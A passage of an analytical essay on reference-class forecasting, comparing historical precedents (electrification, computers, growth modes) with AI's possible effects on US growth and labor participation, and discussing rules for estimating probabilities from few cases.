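The most specific historical claim came from an economist who expected 3.5% growth by 2030, one of the higher forecasts. This economist wrote that it took 50 years for "the median manufacturing company to switch to electricity". In Devine's figures, electric motors passed half of all factory drive capacity in about 1918, some 35 years after their first use, and reached 78% after 46 years. Measured by horsepower, the claim is about 15 years too long.

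It could still be true of companies. Horsepower figures give a steel mill far more weight than a small workshop. Small firms had good reason to switch early, because by 1891 a motor was usually cheaper to run than a small steam engine, but many couldn't get electricity or a loan. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926, finds that many manufacturers did not electrify despite the large gains, and points to finance and infrastructure as reasons. But horsepower is probably the better measure for forecasting national output, since small workshops produce little of the total.

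The economist did not expect AI to take 50 years, and some evidence supports that view. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, but with shorter lags for newer technologies.

Past technology booms can also be used to estimate the size of the effect. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated in 2024 that AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade if it repeated the electricity boom, and 0.8 points if it repeated the computer boom. The surveyed economists expected rapid AI progress to add one point to growth, which is roughly the effect of a second computer boom.

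### The fullest case for the class

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that electricity and the internet are the right comparisons for AI. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing AI methods from three later stages: building products with them, getting people to use the products, and changing organizations and laws to suit. Progress in the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the others. Developers often have to try a product outside the laboratory to learn whether it works reliably there. Self-driving cars needed many years on real roads. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. The last stage is the slowest, and Narayanan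 and Kapoor rely here on David's account of factories that gained little from electricity until their owners rebuilt them.

"AI as Normal Technology" disputes the claim that people have taken up AI faster than any earlier technology. A 2024 survey found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. By the first measure, someone who tried a chatbot once counts as a user, just as a factory with one electric motor would count as electrified.

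Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not require AI progress to stall, so the big advances since their essay appeared don't refute it, though a rapid rise in the share of work that firms hand to AI would. Its main weakness is the comparison with electrification. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, train the workers or found a competing company, so people had to do those things at their own pace. If AI can do them, it could shorten the later stages as well as the first. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulators and customers would still insist on human control where mistakes have serious consequences. That seems likely for hospitals and power grids, but less likely for most of the goods and services that make up GDP.

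### When the growth rate itself changes

Electricity and computers both gave growth a temporary lift. Robin Hanson's rival class, the lasting jumps in growth that he cited against Yudkowsky, comes from his paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years and found three modes, each with its own doubling time:

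| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

The world economy doubles about every twenty years. In Hanson's model, it is still a mixture of farming and industry and hasn't reached full industrial speed. If growth jumped another 144-fold to 246-fold from that full speed, output would double every 9 to 16 days.

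The extrapolation depends on two jumps. The figures for hunting are also little more than guesses about population, since nobody measured output in the Stone Age. Hanson himself thought his data only weakly suggested a new mode within the next century.

The Industrial Revolution looks much less sudden in annual figures. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output grew by about 3% a year from 1801 to 1831. In 1985 Nicholas Crafts lowered the estimate to about 2%, with growth per person of about 0.5%. Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, 0.9% over the next fifty years, and 4.9% between 1950 and 1973, so the growth rate took some 150 years to rise about fifteenfold.

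A supporter of growth modes can answer that 150 years was quick for an economy that needed 909 years to double. The same fraction of today's twenty-year doubling time would be about three years. Two past cases can't settle whether the length of a transition scales with the doubling time or stays roughly fixed in calendar years. Some delays, such as the time needed to build a power plant, don't obviously shrink when the economy grows faster.

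Extrapolating accelerating growth has gone wrong before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026. When that date arrived last month, there were about 8.3 billion people, and population growth had been slowing since the 1960s. The curve was based on the assumption that more people would always lead to still more people, but as families became richer they had fewer children.

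### The arguments about explosive growth

The case for explosive growth is that AI could restore an old feedback loop. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke in the nineteenth century, when rich countries began to turn extra output into higher incomes instead of more children. If AI can do the work of people, firms can again turn output into more workers by building more machines.

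Tom Davidson set out this argument in a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which defined explosive growth as world economic growth of at least 30% a year. He describes three ways to read the past: rely on the last 150 years, when the richest countries grew steadily; rely on the last ten thousand, when growth sped up; or conclude that neither period is much of a guide to this century. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later reviewed the objections. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they put the chance at about 50% by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labor, and allowed that regulation or physical limits could prevent it.

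Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which AI takes over production. In these models, growth typically speeds up and workers' share of income falls. Growth speeds up further in models where AI also does research.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Christopher Tonetti and Charles Jones, one of Korinek's co-authors on the Anthropic scenarios, makes a careful argument against a sudden explosion in growth. It measures how much automation contributed to past American growth and uses the result to project future growth. Growth accelerates in the model, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060.

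The reason is what they call weak links. Suppose a product needs ten equally long tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does nine of them instantly for free. Every worker moves to the tenth task, and output rises tenfold, then stops rising until people get better at that task. The limit is higher if firms can partly make up for a scarce task with more of the abundant ones. It is a hundredfold when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, where zero means fixed proportions and one means there is no limit.

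Jones and Tonetti's slow result depends on machines taking over tasks at roughly the historical pace. Their model was built to fit the past and fits it well, but it can't show that AI will take over tasks as slowly as earlier machines did.

### 32% a year against 2.5%

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the Institute's survey, writes in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that he was shocked by how far his forecast was from the others. He expects US growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, whereas the median forecast was 2.5% among both the economists and the superforecasters.

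The comparison is slightly loose, because the published medians cover 2045 to 2050. McCluskey had kept no record of his answers to the main survey and used those he gave to the Institute's expert panel in February 2026, when the question covered all twenty years. He thinks his forecast for the last five years alone should be higher, which would widen the gap. Applying every rate to the full twenty years shows how large it is already:

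| Forecast | Growth a year | Output in 2050 if 2030 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists and superforecasters, median | 2.5% | 1.6 |
| Economists and superforecasters, 90th percentile | 5% | 2.7 |
| McCluskey, 10th percentile | 11% | 8 |
| McCluskey, median | 32% | 258 |
| McCluskey, 90th percentile | 85% | About 220,000 |

Growth in McCluskey's pessimistic case is more than twice as fast as in the others' optimistic one. He gave rapid AI progress a 49% chance, but this explains little of the gap, because using that probability would raise the economists' forecast by less than half a percentage point. McCluskey expects AI and robots to replace most human labor during the 2030s even if progress up to 2030 is moderate. Growth would then depend on how fast factories can build robots, and he notes that manufacturing can grow by well over 20% a year.

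The model in Hanson's paper is one of those behind the 32%, but McCluskey didn't simply extrapolate it. At 32% a year, output doubles every two and a half years, far more slowly than the two weeks that extrapolation would give. The 32% is also an average, so it could include a sudden change. An economy that grew by 2.5% a year for a little over twelve years and then doubled annually for the rest of the period would average 32% too.

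A simple formula shows what such growth would take. If machines do all the work, output grows as fast as the stock of machines:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out

The US reinvests about 21% of its output, produces about a third of a dollar of output a year per dollar of capital, and loses about 5% of its capital to wear each year. Its capital stock therefore grows about 2% a year (0.21 × 0.33 − 0.05). For 32% growth, each dollar of capital might have to produce a dollar of output a year, with 40% of output reinvested and 8% of capital lost to wear (0.40 × 1 − 0.08). A single factory can produce its own cost in a year, but a whole economy also needs mines, power lines and buildings, which take much longer to pay for themselves.

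People would also have to be nearly unnecessary. With fixed proportions, the weak-links ceiling reaches 258-fold only if people remain essential for less than 0.4% of today's work. With an elasticity of 0.5, they could remain essential for up to about 6%. McCluskey's forecast is plausible if AI and robots can do practically all of today's work, but by this arithmetic it is impossible if they can do only 90%.

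McCluskey complains that the other participants anchored "too heavily on the most salient historical base rates". The historical data beside each survey question may have encouraged this. He also quotes an economist who entered 20% growth for a "material utopia" and added that such numbers become somewhat meaningless. McCluskey thinks the economist saw the possibility but was unwilling to put a useful number on it.

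The economists' reply that no rich economy has sustained double-digit growth is correct, with small exceptions. The US grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943, but it was converting idle factories to war production. Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, grew by about 40% a year from 2020 to 2024 after it began pumping offshore oil. Japan and China grew by about 10% a year for much longer, but they were poorer countries adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

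Arguing from a lack of precedent would also have failed in 1750, when an economist could have said that no country had ever sustained growth of 1% a year per person. Double-digit growth is rare in the historical record, but people did most of the work in every economy the record covers, so it provides little evidence about an economy in which they don't. The surveyed economists mostly doubt that the US will become such an economy by 2050, while McCluskey expects it to happen in the 2030s. He also expects the effects on the whole economy to become obvious around early 2030, so US growth still near 2.5% in 2035 would be strong evidence against his view.

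## Judging whether a past episode belongs in the class

McCluskey and the surveyed economists know the same economic history but disagree about how much of it applies once machines can do most of the work. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the real difficulty with a single case is deciding which objective considerations should constrain people's beliefs about it. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians have proposed six considerations that could help a forecaster decide whether a precedent belongs in the class, though most come from fields with far more cases to count.

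### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. A New York court had to choose a class when it estimated how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled through Kennedy Airport on seven earlier trips. It used the average amount that officers had found on other Nigerian smugglers there in the same period. Shonubi collected tolls on the George Washington Bridge, so the court could have narrowed the class further to Nigerian smugglers who collected tolls.

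Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, uses the Shonubi case to amend the rule. A feature should narrow the class only if it is relevant, meaning that cases with the feature tend to turn out differently from cases without it. Shonubi's job as a toll collector isn't relevant in this sense. The ideal class contains every case that shares all the relevant features of the case being judged.

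That ideal class is often too small to use. Suppose a camera films 20 cars at a junction and 18 of them run the red light. The best estimate of the chance that the next car runs it is 90%, but a standard calculation puts the true share of cars that do so anywhere between about 70% and 97%. Halving the width of that range takes roughly four times as many cars.

A broad class gives a more precise number, but that number may not fit the case in question. Wallmann gives the example of Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian man. In the example, 27.3% of Austrian men smoke, but the share among those aged 32 is known only to lie between 20% and 50%. Reichenbach's rule selects the 27.3% figure, although men of Roland's age may smoke at nearly twice that rate. Thorn, in *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, argues that even minimal information about a narrower class should override the broad figure,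 unless the narrower class is gerrymandered.

A case can also belong to two relevant classes when nobody has data on their overlap. Franklin borrows an example in which 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and asks whether Jones, a Texan philosopher, is one. He calls this problem unsolved and says that any combination of such conflicting figures is unreliable. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn rejects the common view that no inference is possible in such cases.

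Known totals can sometimes resolve a conflict between reference classes. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) retell a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only ten paid. Nine of the ten former boy scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if he is classed as a spectator, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian. But nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so Alfred must have been counted twice and therefore paid. Totals seldom give forecasters such a definite answer, but they can still serve as a check. If someone forecasts each sector's employment from its own precedent, the forecasts still have to add up to a plausible number of workers.

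For advanced AI, the narrowest class, economies in which machines can do most cognitive work, is empty. A reader commenting on *The Technology Bucket Error* defends counting all technology instead, because more examples make an estimate more likely to be correct. That is true only if the added examples come from the same kind of process. Adding the zipper and the dishwasher would make the estimate more precise but not more relevant to AI.

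### The same causal mechanism

Franklin's test of relevance needs data. When data are scarce, a forecaster can ask instead whether the same causes were at work. *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the reference class problem by tying probabilities to a causal model. By that standard, a past episode belongs in the class if the same model could have produced both it and the current shock.

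Whether a past episode belongs in the class depends on how the forecaster describes the mechanism. Tractors, electric motors and computers belong with AI if the mechanism is that machines take over tasks people used to do, but only AI fits if the mechanism is that machines can also do the jobs displaced workers would apply for next. Both descriptions are accurate, and people tend to choose the one that suits their forecast.

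It helps to break an episode into stages. A shock removes jobs, the workers look for others, employers elsewhere hire them or don't, and the government responds. Chinese imports have little in common with AI at the first stage, because they displaced workers through competition from foreign factories rather than by automating office work. But a laid-off furniture maker and a laid-off bookkeeper may have similar trouble finding new work. The China shock is therefore good evidence on how displaced workers fare but poor evidence on how many AI will displace. East Germany is similarly useful as evidence on the effects of government transfers.

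Roth and Tolbert point out that any theory of the causal mechanism must be validated on data, and that two theories may predict equally well. Checking a causal claim can be hard even for episodes with good records, such as the mechanization of cotton picking.

### The same outcome, measured the same way

Measuring the same outcome in every case, as Flyvbjerg's team did for road projects, requires choices even when the outcome is simple. Höltgen notes that a rain forecaster must decide how much rain counts as rain and over what area, and that these decisions depend on value judgments.

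This criterion is hard to meet in economic history. Before 1940, the US census asked people for their usual occupation, not whether they were working or looking for work, so no official participation rate exists for the decades when farming's share of workers fell fastest. Farm mechanization can't supply a base rate for the survey's participation question unless someone reconstructs the rate for those decades.

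A forecaster can often convert different measures to one scale, such as percentage points of total employment per year, but the conversion can hide differences in what was counted. For example, Russian employment figures in 1998 included factory workers who had gone unpaid for six months.

### Cases chosen without looking at how they ended

Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, states a rule for companies that applies just as well to countries. Forecasters may select past cases only by features that are also known for the case at hand. That case's outcome is still unknown, so they must not select past cases by outcome.

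Episodes on a list of hyperinflations are openly chosen by their outcome, and so, less obviously, are the precedents used to forecast growth from AI. People call electricity a general-purpose technology because it ended up in every factory and home. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", but hardly anybody now uses nuclear power as a precedent for AI. A fairer class would contain every technology that informed people expected to transform the economy, and the average effect of those technologies would be smaller.

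The same correction applies to precedents that involved losses. Fear of automation led the US government to set up a national commission on it in 1964, yet unemployment was below 4% two years later. A class of occasions when experts feared mass unemployment from machines would have to include the 1964 episode. Hanson's class of events that somebody predicted and called unique also passes this test, because membership depends on what people said beforehand.

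### Independent cases

Yudkowsky thought an outside view needs independent draws, and the seven precedents are far from independent. Many Americans who left farms took jobs in newly electrified factories. Computers spread through offices while factories were closing, and many of the hyperinflations came out of the Soviet collapse.

If every pair among seven cases had a correlation of 0.3, the seven would provide about as much information as 2.5 independent cases (7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.3)). Related cases can still belong in the class, but counting them as seven independent cases exaggerates the evidence.

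### Predictive success on held-out cases

The remaining proposal is to choose the class that best predicts cases not used to build it. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng 2009) applies this idea to lawsuits. In Cheng's example, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer compares her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The company's lawyer points out that she smokes. Cheng observes that no lawyer would propose "women who own blue handbags, like sushi, and drive a red sedan". Both sides offer plausible classes, so common sense doesn't help the jury choose between them.

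Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. Suppose a researcher plots students' grades against their hours of study. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data, while a curve that passes through every point fits the chance variation in that group and predicts the next group badly. A class that is too broad errs like the straight line, and one that is too narrow errs like the curve. Statisticians have formulas for balancing the two errors.

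The best known is the Akaike information criterion, which works like this on invented numbers. A forecaster has 20 episodes in which machines took over much of a sector's work, and local employment fell for good in four of them. Three of those four were among the ten episodes in rich countries and one was among the ten in poor countries. The base rate for a rich country is 20% if the forecaster uses all the episodes and 30% if only the rich ones count. The formula is:

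score = 2 × number of rates estimated − 2 × log of the probability those rates give the data

The lower score wins.

- One rate for all 20 episodes: 2 × 1 + 2 × 10.01 = 22.0
- Separate rates for rich and poor countries: 2 × 2 + 2 × 9.36 = 22.7

The broad class scores better, but only because 20 cases are too few to show whether rich countries differ. With 200 episodes in the same proportions, the scores would be 202.2 and 191.2, and the narrow class would score clearly better. The formula usually favors a broad class when there are few precedents, so the forecaster shouldn't take that result as evidence that the differences between the cases don't matter.

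Franklin considers Cheng's approach workable but "arguably not well grounded in theory", because statisticians disagree about why simpler models should predict better. Some require only that a curve be smooth, however complicated its formula. Cheng himself acknowledges a larger limit, which is that his method can rank the classes people propose, but nobody knows how to find the best one. A court only has to decide between two parties, whereas the best class for an economic forecast may be one nobody has suggested.

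### What 21,808 companies showed

Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, tested many classes on American companies from 1950 to 2019, leaving out finance and real estate. They ran a backtest, which means applying a forecasting method to past data as if the outcome were unknown and then scoring it. For each company and year, the procedure was:

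1. Collect earlier records of companies, going back 5 to 30 years, whose later growth was already known by that year.
2. Rank these records by one characteristic, such as size or profit margin.
3. Take the 1%, 2.5% or 5% of records closest to the company.
4. Use the growth rates in that slice as the forecast, provided it has at least 20 members.

If the classes are good, a tenth of companies should grow more slowly than the 10th percentile of their class, half should grow more slowly than its median, and so on. The researchers checked nine such points. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the shares the classes implied and the actual shares.

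| Class built from | 1 year ahead | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in profit margin over the past six or seven years | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Size, in 11 fixed classes | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Broad industry (63 groups) | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Narrow industry (250 groups) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Industry classes, which most analysts would try first, did badly. Narrow industry groups also did worse than broad ones, which counts against Reichenbach's rule in its plain form and supports Franklin's amendment. The characteristic used to build a class mattered much more than the class's size. Part of the problem with fixed classes is that a company near the top of one size class is grouped with much smaller companies but not with its slightly larger neighbors.

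Even the worst gap is only about three points, so a better class is unlikely to improve a forecast much. The researchers also compared 336 variants for each horizon and picked the winners after seeing the scores, which slightly inflates the best scores. But the top variants were all close versions of the same measure, so the ranking is probably not luck.

A bigger problem is that the test rewards calibration, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Höltgen notes that a forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The margin classes do carry some information, since the median growth forecast for the following year was about zero for companies near the bottom of the ranking and 4.7% for those near the top.

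Such a class can leave out a company's own history, as the one chosen for Amazon left out its long record of rapid growth. Median sales growth for 2019 in that class was 3.7%, while 43 analysts forecast between 14% and 23% for Amazon. Theising and colleagues suggested that the analysts should question their optimism, but Amazon's sales grew by about 20%. One company's result can't refute the method, which had put the chance of such growth at better than one in ten.

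Theising's follow-up on the same data used several characteristics at once, including past sales growth. Combining them into a few variables before choosing the reference class improved the scores by 38% to 71%, depending on the horizon.

The backtests also break the rule about outcomes, because they include a company only if it still appeared in the data at the end of the forecast period. Just 48% of companies lasted ten years, so the ten-year classes describe how fast companies grow if they survive. Precedents for economic shocks can have the same gap, because an industry that vanished early may have left no statistics.

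### Why economic shocks allow no such test

Theising and colleagues assume that the market works in a similar way over time, so companies from 1985 can inform a forecast for 2018. People dispute that assumption for a shock from advanced AI, and they have far fewer than 300,000 records to check it against.

Roth and Tolbert explain why it takes many cases to settle a disagreement between models. Suppose two hospital models disagree about 1,000 patients, and one gives them a 30% chance of readmission while the other gives 10%. If 280 patients come back, the second model is wrong for this group and the hospital can correct it. Two models that disagree about many people therefore can't both stay well supported for long. McCluskey's 32% and the economists' 2.5% can't be tested this way because they concern one country over one period, and nobody will need the forecast once the outcome is known.

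Höltgen's arithmetic shows how many cases a check requires. Suppose a method's forecasts are too high by 20 percentage points on average. The share of samples in which the average error would look smaller than five points is at most exp(−n × 0.15² ÷ 2), where n is the number of cases. That limit is about 10% for 200 cases and 0.4% for 500. For seven cases it is 92%, so seven accurate-looking forecasts would prove almost nothing.

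David correctly predicted the computer boom from the record of electrification. This is the closest the precedents come to a held-out test, but it is only one success. Forecasters can still test the parts of a forecast that have many past cases, such as how fast firms adopt new tools or which occupations shrink.

### Whether there is a problem at all

Hájek holds that every probability is relative to some condition. Höltgen goes further and writes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Even a fixed class doesn't determine a single probability, because two mortality tables can give the same 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis different chances of reaching 61. For Höltgen, the useful question is which prediction method is calibrated on the events one cares about.

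That works for a life insurer, which has thousands of similar policies and can check the totals every year. Höltgen concedes that when someone makes only a few high-stakes decisions, expecting calibration is "too big of an assumption", and suggests being more risk-averse instead. A finance ministry preparing for AI is in that position. On Höltgen's argument, the ministry should stop looking for the true class, but it still has to choose one.

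### Exempting AI from the comparison

Some people would choose no reference class for AI because they think it is unlike anything before it. The Substack post *But AI Is Different* criticizes this reasoning. It argues that whenever somebody cites a base rate, believers in extreme outcomes imagine an AI powerful enough to make the comparison invalid. It says they place the future system outside every sample, assume that enough intelligence will get around any bottleneck, and claim whatever other differences their argument needs, so no observation can count against them. The post blames this for well-informed people's estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe ranging from 1% to 50%.

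The charge of being hard to refute fits claims without a date better than claims with one. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, which a reader can check. McCluskey's forecast could also look wrong by 2035. Comparisons with past technologies can be just as hard to refute as undated claims. Somebody who expects AI to follow the longest lag in the computer record could explain away weak productivity figures until 2067.

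The post also argues that economists can't agree on how much the internet added to GDP, so they should trust armchair predictions about AI even less. That is a fair warning, but the disagreement also weakens arguments from history, because an episode with a disputed effect can't supply a firm base rate.

A commenter replied that AI has a much clearer mechanism for automating cognitive work than electricity, television, phones or the internet had. The commenter accepts that history is a fairly good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but thinks it is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related point, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that a transformation can be slow and still be different in kind.

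The reply seems right about capability, and it suggests using different evidence for different questions. Past technologies are reasonable evidence on how quickly firms change their habits, at least while people run the firms, but weak evidence on whether displaced workers will find other kinds of work. Researchers can partly measure how much work only people can do by testing AI on work tasks.

### Scoring the seven precedents

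The table scores each precedent for a forecast of US labor force participation and growth up to 2050 that assumes rapid AI progress. Adding up the scores would be a mistake. Nearly every precedent scores poorly on independence, which weakens the whole set as evidence but doesn't help choose among its members. Mechanism distinguishes them better, although scoring it depends most on the forecaster's judgment.

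| Precedent | Enough similar cases | Same mechanism | Same outcome measure | Chosen without its outcome | Independent of the others | Testable on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm mechanization | Yes: most rich countries had it | Partly: machines replaced workers, who could do other jobs | Partly: share of workers, no participation rate before 1940 | Mostly: farming was the largest employer | No: workers moved to electrified factories | Partly: on countries that mechanized later |
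| Deindustrialization | Yes: hundreds of local areas | Partly: different cause, similar trouble for workers | Partly: local employment | Partly: the China studies picked areas by exposure to imports | No: overlapped with computers | Partly: between areas, not for the national total |
| End of the Soviet economy | Partly: some two dozen countries, one shared cause | No: firms lost the ability to produce | Partly: unpaid workers counted as employed | No, unless Poland and other milder cases count too | No: overlapped with hyperinflations | Partly: one country from the others |
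| Hyperinflation | Yes: 71 episodes | No: governments printed money to cover deficits | No: prices | No: the list leaves out countries that escaped | No: many were former Soviet republics | No: a list of hyperinflations alone has nothing to predict |
| Electrification | Partly: many countries, one wave | Partly: firms reorganized slowly, but motors couldn't help them do it | Partly: factory output per hour | No: famous because it succeeded | No: drew workers off farms | Partly: David used it to predict the computer boom |
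| Computers | Partly: many countries, one wave | Partly: they automated office work, but only routine tasks | Mostly: US output per hour | No: famous because they spread everywhere | No: overlapped with factory closures | Not yet: AI would be the first big test |
| Industrial Revolution | No: Britain went first, and others copied it | Partly: machines raised output but still needed people | Partly: later estimates of GDP, with large revisions | No: chosen because growth took off | Mostly: began a century before the others | Partly: on later industrializers, which had a model to follow |

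## Turning a few past cases into a probability

After choosing a reference class, a forecaster still has to turn its cases into a probability. This is hardest when the event has never occurred in the class. Statisticians have several methods for estimating the probability of such events, and the estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

Take one question: will US labor force participation fall by three points or more within five years? The rate was 61.8% in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), so it would have to reach 58.8% by November 2031. The last year with an average that low was 1964. The annual averages of the Bureau of Labor Statistics give 15 separate five-year windows since 1950, with these changes in percentage points:

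| Years | Change | Years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–55 | +0.1 | 1990–95 | +0.1 |
| 1955–60 | +0.1 | 1995–2000 | +0.5 |
| 1960–65 | −0.5 | 2000–05 | −1.1 |
| 1965–70 | +1.5 | 2005–10 | −1.3 |
| 1970–75 | +0.8 | 2010–15 | −2.0 |
| 1975–80 | +2.6 | 2015–20 | −1.0 |
| 1980–85 | +1.0 | 2020–25 | +0.7 |
| 1985–90 | +1.7 | | |

The largest fall was 2.0 points, so the count of three-point falls is zero out of 15.

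### Rules for a count of zero

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the oldest remedy in the eighteenth century. If something has happened s times in n trials, his rule of succession puts the chance that it happens next time at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). This amounts to adding two imaginary windows to the record, one with a fall and one without:

(0 + 1) ÷ (15 + 2) = 1/17, or 5.9%

A version named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys adds only half a window of each kind:

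(0 + 0.5) ÷ (15 + 1) = 1/32, or 3.1%

Laplace's rule starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, while the Jeffreys rule starts with extra weight on rates near 0% or 100%. With so few cases, switching from Laplace's rule to the Jeffreys rule nearly halves the estimated probability.

Both rules also assume that a fall will come sooner or later. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses the biologist's alternative, which allows for the possibility that one never will. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that a three-point fall is impossible. After 15 windows without one, that chance rises to 16/17, and the chance of a fall in the next window is 1/17 × 1/17, or 0.35%. That looks far too low for participation, because the rate fell by 2.8 points between 2008 and 2013.

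Fifteen windows are also too few to rule out a much higher rate. If the true chance of a fall were 18% per window, 15 in a row without one would still occur about one time in twenty.

### One record, many answers

The forecaster's choice of windows matters as much as the rule:

| How the forecaster uses the record | Three-point falls | Chance in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| Separate windows, Laplace | 0 of 15 | 5.9% |
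| Separate windows, Jeffreys | 0 of 15 | 3.1% |
| Overlapping windows, Laplace | 0 of 71 | 1.4% |
| Separate windows since 2000, Laplace | 0 of 5 | 14.3% |
| Separate windows, any single month counts, Laplace | 1 of 15 | 11.8% |
| Bell curve fitted to the 15 changes | | 0.5% |

Starting a new window every year gives 71 windows instead of 15 and lowers the estimate to 1.4%. But 71 overlapping windows hold little more information than 15 separate ones, because neighbouring windows such as 2008–13 and 2009–14 share four of their five years. Overlapping windows are still useful for finding near misses. The fall of 2.8 points doesn't appear in the separate windows because it straddles two of them. If the question had been about a fall of 2.5 points or more, the separate windows starting in 1950 would still show none, but a set starting in 1953 would show one in 14, and Laplace's rule would give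 12.5%.

The single-month row comes from the pandemic's three-point drop, which was so brief that the annual average fell by only 1.4 points. A forecaster has to decide beforehand whether a drop that brief counts.

Changing the length of the window can have a small or large effect. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects a flaw in applying the rule to events over time, which is that the answer can depend on how finely one divides the record. With no events in 75 years, the corrected version puts the chance over the next five at 5 ÷ (75 + 5), or 6.3%, close to Laplace's 5.9%. This works for sudden events, but participation can also fall gradually, and a gradual fall adds up over ten years. Participation fell by more than three points in one of the seven decades since 1955 (3.3 points, from 2005 to 2015), so Laplace's rule gives 2/9, or 22%, for the next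 decade. Halving this for a five-year forecast would give 11%, but that would treat a gradual fall as a sudden one.

### Ordinary years and a new cause

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that the rule suits someone who has no reason to think one rate more likely than another. Laplace assumed the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years and used the rule to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that it would rise the next day, but someone who knows why the sun rises can make a better estimate.

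Economists also know a fair amount about why participation moves. *Labor force participation* (Fullerton, 1999) shows that most of the rise between 1950 and 1998 came in the twenty years after 1970, when the baby boomers reached working age and the rate for women rose by 14.2 points. Neither change can happen again on that scale, so the four windows from 1970 to 1990 are poor evidence about the 2030s. The population is also aging, which can lower participation even in a healthy economy (FRED, *Labor Force Participation Rate*). Both points are reasons to rely on the windows since 2000, when participation fell by an average of 0.9 points per window. But there are only five of them, and the 14.3% depends mostly on the two imaginary windows that Laplace's rule adds.

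As with growth, the record contains hardly any evidence about machines that can do most office work. A count from ordinary years is best treated as a rough estimate of what recessions, pandemics, aging and other old causes would do by themselves. The same is true of the 3.7% yearly chance of an economic crisis that Barro and Ursúa's data imply.

### An event that has never happened

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) tackled a harder version of the problem, estimating the probability that by 2036 somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Researchers had been trying since 1956, so Davidson counted 64 years of failure. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the sixteen years to 2036.

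Davidson thought this much too high. Before any trials, Laplace's rule gives success and failure even odds. In 1956 it would therefore have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years using one-year trials, 83% using two-year trials, and 99% using monthly trials. Very ambitious research seldom succeeds in its first year, and the rule doesn't account for that.

His remedy is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is:

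1 ÷ (N + n/v)

The larger v is, the more slowly the forecaster gives up the starting belief. Laplace's rule sets N at 2 and v at 1, which gives 1/17 for the participation question. Keeping N at 2 and lowering v to one half gives the Jeffreys answer, 1/32. A forecaster who would have expected a three-point fall in one five-year period out of twenty sets N at 20 and, with v at 1, gets 1/35, or 2.9%.

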